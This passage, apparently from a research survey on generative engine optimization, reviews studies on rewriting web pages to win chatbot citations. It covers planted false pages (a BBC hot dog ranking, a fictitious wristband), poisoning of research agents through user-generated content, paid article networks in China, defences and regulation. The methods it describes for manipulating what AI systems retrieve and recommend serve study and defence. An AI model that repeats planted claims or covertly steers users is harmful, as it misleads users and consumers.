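*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023; formally published in 2024) introduced the term generative engine optimization and the test that most later studies have copied. The test uses GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 questions, some from real users of Google and Bing and others written by GPT-4. For each question, the researchers saved the text of the top five Google results.

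They gave the five pages to GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked it for an answer with citations. Then they picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and asked again. They generated five answers each time to reduce the effect of chance.

A page cited in a written answer has no rank, so the researchers needed another measure of success. Their *position-adjusted word count* gives a page credit for the words in each sentence that cites it, with more credit for earlier sentences:

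score = sum of (words in sentence × *e*^(−position/*N*)) / words in the whole answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and *N* is the number of sentences in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The researchers then rescale the scores so that they add up to 100%. Suppose an answer has three sentences, each citing a different page:

| Sentence | Page cited | Words | Weight | Score | Share |
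|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | *e*^(−1/3) = 0.717 | 0.261 | 49% |
| 2 | B | 15 | *e*^(−2/3) = 0.513 | 0.140 | 26% |
| 3 | C | 20 | *e*^(−1) = 0.368 | 0.134 | 25% |

Page C ends up slightly behind page B, although its sentence is longer, because that sentence comes last. The weights assume that people pay more attention to the start of an answer. The researchers based this assumption on studies of clicks in ordinary search results and did not observe anyone reading the answers.

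With five pages per question, a page that nobody has rewritten gets about a fifth of the answer. The nine methods changed that share as follows:

| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% |
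| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7% |

The widely quoted gain of "up to 40%" comes from adding quotations, which raised a page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 41%, but only about 8 percentage points. Repeating keywords, an old tactic for ranking higher in search results, lowered that share.

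The test did not ensure that the added material was true. In one example, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim of a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once and compared the results by Google rank. Citing sources raised the fifth-ranked page's share of the answer by 115.1% and cut the top page's share by 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects. The researchers concluded that these methods could help small websites compete with large ones. But a fifth-ranked page probably starts with a small share, which is easy to double. If the top page began with 40% of the answer and the fifth with 5%, they would end with about 28% and 11%.

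### Before the model reads the page

The researchers had already placed the rewritten page among the five that the model would read. All these gains depend on that advantage, which real pages don't have. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most later studies also keep the set of retrieved pages fixed.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies published between November 2023 and July 2026, breaks down the chance of a citation into three parts:

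P(cited) = P(the system searches) × P(it retrieves the page) × P(it cites the page once retrieved)

Aggarwal and colleagues studied only the last stage. Suppose a system always searches, and a rewrite raises a retrieved page's chance of citation from 50% to 60% but lowers its chance of retrieval from 40% to 30%. Its overall chance of citation then falls from 20% to 18%. Whether the system searches at all also matters. Martinez points out that ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of its runs in the study by Schulte and colleagues, so no change to a web page could have directly affected those answers.

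Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, tested all the later stages together. They built a search engine with 171,003 web pages and gave it 2,700 questions. The engine retrieves candidate pages mainly by matching words, a second model reorders them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each question, they picked one of the ten pages at random, had a model rewrite it without seeing the question, put it back in the index and ran the search again.

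They tried ten ways of rewriting, eight of them from the 2023 study. They applied each to the main text, to structural information such as titles, headings and page descriptions, and to both. The averages were:

| | Before | Main text rewritten | Structural information rewritten | Both rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page among the first 20 retrieved | 58% | 53% | 71% | 67% |
| Page among the best 10 after reordering | 100% | 84% | 83% | 75% |
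| Page cited | 50% | 47% | 52% | 48% |

Rewriting the main text, which most earlier studies had tested, made pages less likely to appear at each stage. Some rewrites removed words that people search for, such as one that replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines".

The worst result came from AutoGEO, a method that learns rules from the pages a model prefers to cite. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduced the method, and Martinez gives its average gain as 36% when the model already has the page. In SAGEO Arena, AutoGEO cut the citation rate from 50% to 39%, partly because it made pages much longer and diluted their keywords.

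The gains that remained were mostly small. Adding statistics to the structural information worked best of the ten methods, raising the citation rate to 54%. Kim and colleagues then designed a method for the whole process, which raised the rate to 58%. It puts important names and numbers in the title and description, states the main claim early and replaces vague pronouns with names. They designed it after seeing the earlier results and tested it in the same environment, so it may do less well elsewhere.

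The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from rewriting. Every page started in the top ten, so a change in order could push a page out but never bring one in, and 5.8% of the pages fell only from tenth place to eleventh. The losses in retrieval also depended on matching by words. When the researchers compared meanings instead, the average loss from rewriting the main text shrank from 9% to 2%.

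Shopping was the only one of the nine subject areas in which every method made citation less likely. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages already suit their customers, who ask casual questions such as "gift ideas for my friend". A more formal page full of statistics may fit these questions less well. This result is a problem for firms that offer rewriting, because companies that sell products have the most obvious reason to pay for it.

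*C-SEO Bench* (2025) had already cast doubt on general rewriting methods, even when the model had the page in its input. Martinez reports that the paper tested 54 combinations of method and subject area and found a statistically significant gain in only three. Moving a page higher in the list that the model reads had more effect than most rewrites.

### When rivals rewrite their pages too

In GEO-bench, the five pages' shares always add up to 100%, so a gain for one page is a loss for the others. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, measured what happens as more of them compete. The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, rewrote between none and all four of a page's rivals. The table gives the page's share of the answer when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote it:

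| Change to the page | No rivals rewritten | Average over zero to four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Add quotations | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| Add statistics | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| AutoGEO | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| Competitor-aware method | 32.6% | 29.9% |

Once all four rivals had rewritten their pages, a page that used any single method had a smaller share than if nobody had changed anything. *C-SEO Bench* found the same pattern with rankings of products and video games. Early adopters gained, but their advantage approached zero as everyone else adopted the method.

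The gains therefore largely cancel out, but website owners still have a reason to rewrite, because a page left unchanged loses share to the others. Law school deans were in the same position when they kept printing brochures that their colleagues threw away. The gains cancel partly because the metric measures each page's share of the answer. If five equally good pages improve equally, each still gets a fifth, even if readers now get a much better answer. The shares would be the same if all five pages had only added empty phrases.

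Sourirajan and colleagues' own method trains a model to read all five pages and choose which of 15 kinds of rewriting to combine. Its share fell by only 11.4% between no competition and full competition, but its rivals used random combinations, quotations or AutoGEO. The researchers did not test it against rivals using the same method, which it would face if it became popular.

The method also changed what the pages said. A language model rated their faithfulness to the originals at 4.90 after rewriting, compared with 8.29 without it. The researchers reply that this score counts any addition as unfaithful, even a true one. They had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, but their measurements can't show how often it followed that instruction.

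Adding quotations, the best method in 2023, gained less than 10% here even without competition. Quotations may have less effect on the newer model. The ban on invented quotations may also have weakened the method, and the two studies weight positions slightly differently. Shortening the page by about half produced a share of 23.4%, higher than adding either quotations or statistics.

### Added substance or better presentation

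Readers benefit from this contest if pages have to add useful information to win. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, looked for the reasons why a model ignores a page it has retrieved. They compared 949 pairs of pages in which the model had cited one and ignored the other:

- In 65.5% of pairs, the ignored page lacked information that answered the question. For example, a page with British tax deadlines doesn't help an American.
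- In 23.6%, the system couldn't read the page properly, often because of how someone had built the website.
- In 5.4%, the information was there but badly presented.
- In 5.5%, the researchers found nothing wrong with the page itself.

A language model made these diagnoses, and people who checked 100 of them agreed with 84%. The figure for presentation is almost certainly too low, because each page counted only under the first problem found. A page that was both incomplete and badly written counted only as incomplete.

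The same paper's repair experiment suggests that presentation matters more. The researchers built AgentGEO, a program that diagnoses why a model did not cite a page and edits only the relevant part. They tested it on 204 pages, with 40 new questions for each. The citation rate rose from 56.6% to 79.5%, although the program changed only about 5% of the text. Simplifying the language of the whole page, which should add no facts, raised the rate to 71.1%, while adding statistics raised it only to 60.5%. Simplification helped less, adding only about 5 points, when the model extracted evidence from the pages before writing its answer.

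AgentGEO's edits also helped pages get retrieved. In a test where each page competed with 50 others for ten places, the overall citation rate rose from 43.6% to 59.8%. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found an average loss from rewriting the main text. The most likely explanation is that adding missing information adds words people search for, whereas changing the style may remove them. AgentGEO also had 20 practice questions for each page, which Kim and colleagues' rewriting model lacked.

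The model still didn't cite some pages after the program had fixed the problem it diagnosed. One was a university's page about a machine learning course. When asked for the best online machine learning courses, the model still cited Coursera, a course platform, instead. Tian and colleagues attribute this to Coursera's reputation. Coursera may also be a better answer because the question asked for several courses and the university's page was about one.

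Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, tried to measure how much individual features of a page contribute to its citations. They described a page by 13 features, such as its use of statistics, headings and technical terms, and searched for the combination that got the most citations. They measured each feature's contribution by holding it at its minimum. Statistics and cited sources contributed most, and headings, lists and length gave smaller but steadier gains. Fluency and a focus on keywords sometimes reduced visibility.

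A language model wrote the pages as advertisements, with instructions to include impressive statistics about the brand and "authentic-sounding quotes". The experiment therefore shows that models favour text that looks like evidence, but it can't show whether they favour real evidence.

Liu and Xu also found that the nine methods from 2023 work differently depending on whether a person or an AI wrote the page. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, the methods reduced AI-written pages' average share from 13.3% to between 10.9% and 12.2%. Most of them slightly helped pages written by people. These simple methods may become less useful if AI writes more of the web.

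The evidence for relevance is stronger than for any of these features. Martinez describes an experiment with 252,000 trials on six language models, in which a page's relevance to the question and its position among the sources most affected whether the model cited it first. Clear prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone did little. A business that wants citations therefore has much better reason to answer its customers' questions on its website than to pay for a more confident tone.

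### A defence and its cost

Researchers have also shown that text written for a model rather than for human readers can change which products the model recommends. Companies that run generative search can look for false claims or hidden instructions, but a rewritten page may contain neither and may simply give the same facts in a form that models prefer.

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for this harder case. The first stage trains the model that ranks the retrieved pages to place an original page above its rewritten version. The second gives the model that writes the answer written lessons from earlier successes and failures, including warnings against rejecting good sources. Neither stage requires retraining that model, so a company could also use the defence with a model it rents from someone else.

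The researchers tested seven rewriting methods on five language models. On average, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 50.32% to 6.20% and preserved 94.12% of the use of honest evidence. Answer quality hardly changed. After training on only 36 cases, the defence also worked against methods that were not in its training data.

Losing about 6% of honest evidence could affect many pages, because honest pages may greatly outnumber manipulated ones. Suppose there are 50 attacks, and answers would otherwise use honest pages 1,000 times. The defence would reduce successful attacks from about 25 to 3, but it would also remove about 59 uses of honest pages. Readers may not notice if another good page takes the lost page's place, but the lost page's owner would. As in strategic classification, stopping cheats would also harm some honest participants.

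The defence also can't detect the motive for rewriting a page. Li and colleagues define an attack by its malicious purpose, but in training they treat the rewritten version of a page as the attack. If a small shop adds accurate statistics to its website, the result could look much like an attack. Martinez warns that strict filters may penalise small publishers that describe their products honestly, while loose ones favour companies that can produce large amounts of text.

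### From the laboratory to live products and sales

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, ran a more realistic test by publishing pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six versions of a product with the same specifications and prices within 0.2% of a base price. One version kept its original text, and the other five had rewritten descriptions and customer reviews. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking.

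One method, CORE, revises text in response to earlier rankings. Its versions came first for 66 to 76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance, while the original text came first for at most 10%. The products were practically identical, so the higher rankings reflected the text rather than the quality of the product. But the researchers had used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve CORE's text before the test, which makes its success with ChatGPT less surprising.

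The result also varied with the chatbot and the order of the page addresses. Any two chatbots chose the same winner for only 49 to 66% of brands. With equal prices, CORE came first in 82.5% of Gemini's rankings when the researchers shuffled the page addresses, but in less than 30% when they used either of two fixed orders. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, usually put CORE last. A company could pay for rewriting that helps it with one chatbot and hurts it with another.

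An automatic fact check flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the method that adds statistics, because they contained numbers that the product specifications didn't support. Moving flagged products to the bottom of the rankings stopped that method from winning, but raised CORE's success rate with ChatGPT from 82.5% to 86.3%.

Kong and colleagues' main test still skipped retrieval, because the chatbots already had the addresses. Tian and colleagues also skipped it in a trial where they told ChatGPT to fetch their repaired pages. ChatGPT cited 48% of the repaired pages and 39% of the originals. With 160 questions, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is about 11 percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent, so chance could explain it.

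Better wording on a page won't help if the system never opens it, and getting found may be the harder problem for a new company. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them 3.32% of the time when asked only for that kind of product.

The evidence on business results is weaker still. Martinez considers the claim that optimisation raises visibility by 40% false as a general statement, and has very low confidence that citations predict clicks or revenue. The most informative study in the survey, by Watanabe and Nakayashiki, followed one website after its owners rewrote some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level across the site, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose, to 3.5 times their earlier level, as more people used ChatGPT. After allowing for this growth,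 the researchers estimated that rewriting had multiplied visits by 1.82. When they compared this increase with ordinary changes at other times, the p-value was 0.16, so it could have been chance. None of the 45 studies established that rewriting a page increased sales.

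## False pages, paid promotion and the rules against them

The rewriting experiments mostly gave a chatbot the page and measured its response. In early 2026, a BBC journalist and China's state broadcaster each published made-up information on the open web, then asked public chatbots about it to test whether they would find and repeat it.

### Two inventions on the live web

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his own website that ranked tech journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. He also listed invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that ChatGPT and Google were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You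 Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* adds that Gemini copied his text almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Claude may have filtered out the page as unreliable, or may not have found it yet.

The answers changed after Germain published his story. Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview no longer named any journalist, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, described the claim as misleading or a joke. The companies may have intervened, or the systems may have retrieved the news coverage that explained the trick. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. Google's AI Overview repeated that ranking when his interviewer at Scientific American looked it up, so any general fix Google had made by then did not cover this case.

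The Chinese broadcaster CCTV tried something closer to a real product, a fictitious smart wristband called the Apollo-9, which it featured on its yearly consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026. The wristband supposedly had "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a needle-free blood sugar monitor. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending it within hours of more than a dozen promotional articles appearing. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, several platforms were recommending it three days later.

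This case is more serious than the hot dog case, because people do ask about wristbands and real manufacturers compete for a place in the answer. It is also less well documented, since neither account gives the exact questions or the number of attempts. Chatbot answers vary so much that a television crew could have shown one success after many failures. ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected, and Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. Alibaba's statement does not show that Qwen's answers were unaffected, because planted pages work by changing what a model reads.

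### Why an obscure question is the easy case

Germain succeeded with one page because nobody else had written about the subject. Futurism explains that the models' training data contained no answer, so the systems had to search the web. Pages usually compete for the few places in a model's input, but his had no competitors. A false page about the capital of France would compete with millions of true ones, and the model's training data would already contain the correct answer.

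The harm is also limited because hardly anyone would have come across the false answer by accident. Gizmodo notes that Google's figures show practically no searches for the subject. Narrow questions that people ask before spending money are more dangerous. Gizmodo reports that the results for "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey" came directly from press releases promoting the clinics.

Even a little competition can make the trick harder. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her first in the hot dog ranking, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks the BBC's article and several blog posts strengthened his position by repeating his claim, even though the BBC said it was false. This was one failed attempt, and Germain couldn't remember which chatbot was involved, but it suggests that debunking a false claim can add to the pages that support it, at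 least for a while.

The analytics firm Ahrefs ran a longer test with real products. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* (Makosiewicz, 2026) reports that the firm published 34 pages promoting either its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, or its established software, then collected 9,886 answers from four chatbots between February and May. The conference appeared in 72 combinations of chatbot and question where it had been absent before, and the answer cited one of the company's pages in 82% of these cases. For the software, the figure was 6%, because chatbots already had many other sources about it.

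The conference also did much better on the narrower question, appearing in 66.4% of answers about the best search engine optimization conferences, compared with 15.8% of answers about the best marketing conferences. Fewer rivals may explain the difference, but so may relevance, since the event is about search. The results also varied by chatbot. On one question, Copilot named the conference in 65% of its May answers, while ChatGPT never named it.

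The "before" period lasted only six days, so chance could account for some of the apparent absences. The gains were also unstable. About a quarter of the citations appeared only once, and the others appeared on roughly one day in three between their first and last appearance. A company that buys or writes such pages therefore improves its odds only temporarily.

### Questions with many competing pages

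Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with sources. The questions were on subjects that many people have already written about, such as where to eat Mexican food near Austin or which antivirus software to use. For 176 questions on 11 topics, 17 to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and YouTube. The same few pages often came up again when the researchers reworded a question. Having many pages on a subject therefore gives less protection against false ones than one might expect, because the agents read a small and fairly predictable selection.

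The researchers posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for something that doesn't exist, such as an imaginary restaurant. When they altered a single page per topic, the results were:

| Research agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report then named the invention | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
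| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Even on well-covered topics, between a fifth and about a third of the reports included made-up information from one altered page among many.

The method worked less well for some topics. Once the altered page had reached an agent, an imaginary brunch place appeared in 30 to 89% of reports, depending on the agent, but an imaginary cryptocurrency investment appeared in only 0 to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to discount information about unknown cryptocurrencies. The method could rarely be used for weight-loss supplements, because almost no public discussion page came up repeatedly. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so chance may explain some of these differences.

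After moderators of a supplements forum reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation and changed their rules, the researchers also asked the agent 460 more varied questions about supplements. It recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

These rates may not apply to commercial products. An old model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reports. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's or Google's research agents without putting false claims on the real web, so they could only count those agents' citations. Sites with public posts supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, so the two may differ greatly in how exposed they are to false claims.

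Every defence in the study either failed or had a drawback. Software that looks for unnatural text would have removed genuine posts instead of the planted ones, because the planted text was more fluent. Blocking every site with public posts stopped the attack but also removed genuine advice. Measured quality fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, though the researchers think their scale misses much of what forum posts contribute. For a question about cancelling a contract, for example, other customers' experiences may be the best evidence available.

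### Companies that put themselves first

Many companies promote real products by publishing a "best of" list with themselves at the top. Germain told Scientific American that ChatGPT cites such self-ranking lists in about 44% of cases. The figure seems to come from *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), but there it covers "best of" lists by any author, including independent reviewers. Those lists made up 43.8% of the sources that ChatGPT used for 750 questions about software, agencies and consumer products.

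Allsopp, who works for Ahrefs, also counted lists on the websites of companies that ChatGPT recommended. They appeared among the sources for 34% of the software questions, 17.2% of the agency questions and 4% of the product questions. In Google's ordinary results, 169 of 250 searches for the best software of some kind turned up a list whose publisher ranked itself first. The tactic is therefore common in business software but rare among makers of consumer goods, which Allsopp illustrates by pointing out that Nike won't publish a page recommending Reebok.

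An AI answer can cite a company's page without recommending the company. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray examined Google's AI Overviews for 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June 2026. She found that Google cited 323 lists in which publishers ranked themselves, but didn't recommend the publisher in 224 cases (69%). Similarly, in Ahrefs's experiment, 43% of the answers that cited a page promoting its conference didn't mention the conference.

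Ray believes that Google changed how it treats these lists, but simple counting could produce much the same result. Suppose an answer draws on four lists, each by a different small company that puts itself first and the same three famous rivals below. Each small company appears on one list, while each rival appears on all four. A model that favours the names it sees most often will recommend the rivals, so each small company will have paid for a page that helps its rivals.

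Chatbots also favour famous names without reading any lists. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that the preference for market leaders was unchanged when the researchers turned off web search. A small company that publishes a list has to overcome that preference as well as its rivals' pages.

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to count optimised pages of every kind. They trained a program to recognise pages rewritten for generative search, and ran it on 10,095 pages from Google's search results and Gemini's sources for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of the pages. The share rose from 7.0% for pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% for those last modified in 2026.

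The trend is more convincing than the exact numbers. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pages would flag about 500 of these pages even if nobody had optimised any. In tests, the program also wrongly flagged AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, by about 11 percentage points. Some of the apparent rise could therefore come from the growth of AI-written text. Chu and colleagues call their figures estimates for this reason.

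### Paid articles in China

Chinese companies can buy placement openly. The China Media Project reports that three-month subscriptions to GEO services on shopping sites cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. Its founder said businesses all hope others will not manipulate chatbots, while doing it themselves.

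Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped one of these networks. They ordered two articles about an invented company and noted which accounts published them. Then they looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients and showed signs of coordination, such as copied titles. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese content platforms and estimated that these had published 466,357 promotional articles. Of those promoting lesser-known clients, 96% advertised ordinary goods and services. Ranked lists grew from 16% of promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. These accounts present themselves as experts or news outlets, but half have nine followers or fewer, so their articles are presumably meant for machines to read.

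In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, questions that these articles target. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure includes only pages by accounts they had identified, while the upper one includes every page that names the client, even genuine news and reviews. In two of three answers about road bikes, Baidu's chatbot Wenxin described the makers as "one king and four queens". The brand it called the king was a client of the network, which had published 1,185 articles naming it. Fifty-one of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers had the brand or the slogan in their titles.

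In a separate test on eight of the systems, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. The clients' rate is remarkably high for little-known companies and seems to conflict with the finding that chatbots favour market leaders. But the test covered only 14 clients, all with sustained campaigns, and companies may keep paying because the service works unusually well for them. The clients might also have been fairly popular already. A comparison with similar small brands that bought no articles would show the articles' effect more clearly.

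The trade also targets investors. In August 2026 Caixin Global reported that listed companies and their public relations firms were meeting GEO vendors before earnings announcements. A vendor would check what answers investors were already getting from chatbots, write articles that supported the company's preferred account, and spread them across sites that the chatbots drew on. Some clients wanted to bury bad news about themselves, and others to spread bad news about competitors. The service cost around 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month.

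An executive in the business told Caixin that vendors guarantee that 80 to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot will see the tailored version. This is a sales claim that vendors have no obvious way to check, since they can run their own test questions but can't see other people's conversations. Official filings and independent reporting also cover a company's results, so influencing answers about them should be much harder than promoting an unknown wristband. The Caixin report is good evidence that companies want to influence these answers, but it doesn't establish that they succeed.

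### Google's rules and their effects

On 15 May 2026 Google extended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from its results. A company that publishes hundreds of near-identical lists probably also breaks Google's older rule against mass-producing pages of little value. A single accurate list in which the publisher ranks itself first doesn't clearly match any of the policy's examples.

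Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, points to research from Cornell Tech, where Zhang and colleagues work. Their study helps explain why enforcement is hard. Planted text can sit in one comment on an otherwise useful Reddit page, so removing the page would punish everyone else who wrote there. Google's penalties also don't apply to other search engines. Allsopp found that many questionable sites did well in Microsoft's Bing but not in Google.

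The clearest sign of enforcement came before the new policy. Ray reports that around 20 January 2026, dozens of sites that relied heavily on self-ranking lists began to lose visitors from Google. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites losses of 29 to 49% of search visibility at several software companies within weeks. Ray looked at more than 40 affected sites and found that most had also mass-produced AI-written pages, so the lists may not have been the main reason for the losses.

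Later figures are mixed. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports Indig's finding that lists of all kinds still appeared on 55.1% of the first pages of results he studied. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's AI answers had become less likely to cite self-ranking lists by October. When they cited one, they left out its publisher 83% of the time, up from 69% in Ray's earlier count. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial interest, since consultants like her sell help to sites that Google has penalised.

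These findings are compatible if Google penalised the worst offenders while other companies' lists picked up some of the lost visitors. Google may also treat a list differently in its ordinary results and in its AI answers. None of the figures isolates the effect of the May policy, because Google released four spam updates in 2026 and other changes happened at the same time.

Google staff have continued to argue against the tactic. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Mueller, who works on Google's search engine, advised companies in October not to use tricks such as these lists because Google's systems would eventually catch up. The word "eventually" suggests that some of the tricks still worked. In November a Google marketing account was still urging companies to change their content, according to *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10'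 Listicles. Here's Its Example* (Southern, 2026).

### Action by Chinese regulators

China had no specific rules for GEO services when CCTV showed the Apollo-9, according to Cheng. Its Advertising Law already required advertisements to be identifiable, and Tang and colleagues note that a 2024 guide applies this requirement to unlabelled promotion online. After the broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and a later bulletin described malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

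The campaign has not ended the trade. Seven months after the broadcast, all nine systems that Tang and colleagues tested cited the network's articles, including Tencent's Yuanbao, which Caixin reports has several layers of filtering. The regulators had targeted individual vendors and articles, but a network can move its clients to other accounts. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms need to look for coordination between accounts, because each article looks ordinary by itself.

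Stricter control has its own risks. Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China proposed an official "white list" of trusted sources. This would make it harder to promote an imaginary wristband, but whoever compiled the list would have power over what chatbots can use as evidence. The China Media Project warns that Chinese officials have long used the language of contamination to justify political censorship, and that real harm to consumers can help legitimise excessive measures.

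### Where legitimate promotion ends

In their June 2026 position paper, Wen and colleagues distinguish benign from malicious optimization mainly by whether it is truthful. They call it benign to make accurate information easier to find and check, and malicious to use invented statistics, fake endorsements or instructions aimed at the model. By this test, the Apollo-9 case is clearly malicious and a shop that publishes correct prices is clearly benign. An accurate article that conceals who paid for it is harder to classify.

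Google allows paid links if the publisher marks them as such, and sponsored articles if they are meant to reach readers directly rather than to manipulate rankings. That distinction is hard to apply when a page serves both purposes. A conference organiser who adds a real event to a list of conferences helps readers and also makes chatbots more likely to recommend the event. Makosiewicz advises including yourself where you belong but not declaring yourself the winner.

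American advertising rules require clear labels on paid promotion, and Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining listicles* that consumer review rules now bear on self-ranking lists too. But a label on a web page does little for someone who reads only the chatbot's summary. Wen and colleagues therefore want chatbots to include a label in the answer when their evidence contains a clear commercial signal, such as a sponsorship tag or an affiliate link. They would rather miss some paid material than label unpaid pages, since a false label could make readers distrust good information.

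This would leave out the worst cases. The Chinese accounts pose as experts and news outlets, so a system that relies on sponsorship tags would probably miss them and put the warning label only on companies that disclose their payments. Wen and colleagues recognise that firms can already gain by concealing promotion, and they want platforms to demote sources that do so. Platforms would first have to find those sources, which Tang and colleagues did only by making a purchase of their own and running hundreds of searches.

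Wen and colleagues want to limit the influence of the few pages that a system retrieves. They suggest that chatbots explain why they chose their sources and offer a second answer based on different evidence. They also propose that regulators require companies to outline how their systems select sources, and that outside auditors ask the same questions repeatedly and record how the answers change. They estimate that an audit would cost about $50 to $300, which makes auditing the easiest proposal to try.

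To show how sensitive the systems are, Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions and found that Gemini models cited a different set of websites every time. But chatbots often change their sources even when someone repeats a question word for word, so the rewording may not have caused all the difference. Critics of the proposals could also say that users can already check the citations. Wen and colleagues reply that a list of citations doesn't show which pages the system rejected. A second set of evidence would help with that, unless the same promoters had filled it too.

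Self-ranking lists need much simpler disclosure, because the web address usually shows the connection. A chatbot could tell the user that the maker of the top product wrote the list. Allsopp found that almost every company that writes such a list refers to itself in the third person, as if someone else had chosen the winner.

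## Whether people act on what chatbots recommend

Companies that pay for articles or rank themselves first assume that customers follow chatbots' advice. If customers ignore it, a chatbot could favour the same brands for years without changing how much any of them sells. Recent experiments directly test whether people follow the advice, though mostly on small choices such as which book to read.

### Choosing a book

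In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book from a real Kindle catalogue. Some used a search page, and others a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and promoted them in different ways. Readers unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a promoted book about 20% of the time.

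| How the researchers promoted the books | Readers who chose a promoted book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

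The promoted books were chosen at random, so their quality can't explain these differences. The chatbot's arguments had a large effect, but putting a book first had little. The effect of an ordinary recommendation probably falls between those in the second and third rows, since a chatbot usually gives reasons for naming a product but hasn't been told to sell it. The labels lowered the persuasion rate by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The labels that Wen and colleagues want in chatbot answers may therefore inform users without changing what they choose.

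The results allow a rough estimate of *a*, the fraction of people in the two-city example who follow the chatbot. If a fraction *a* of readers take a promoted book because of the promotion and the others choose at random, then

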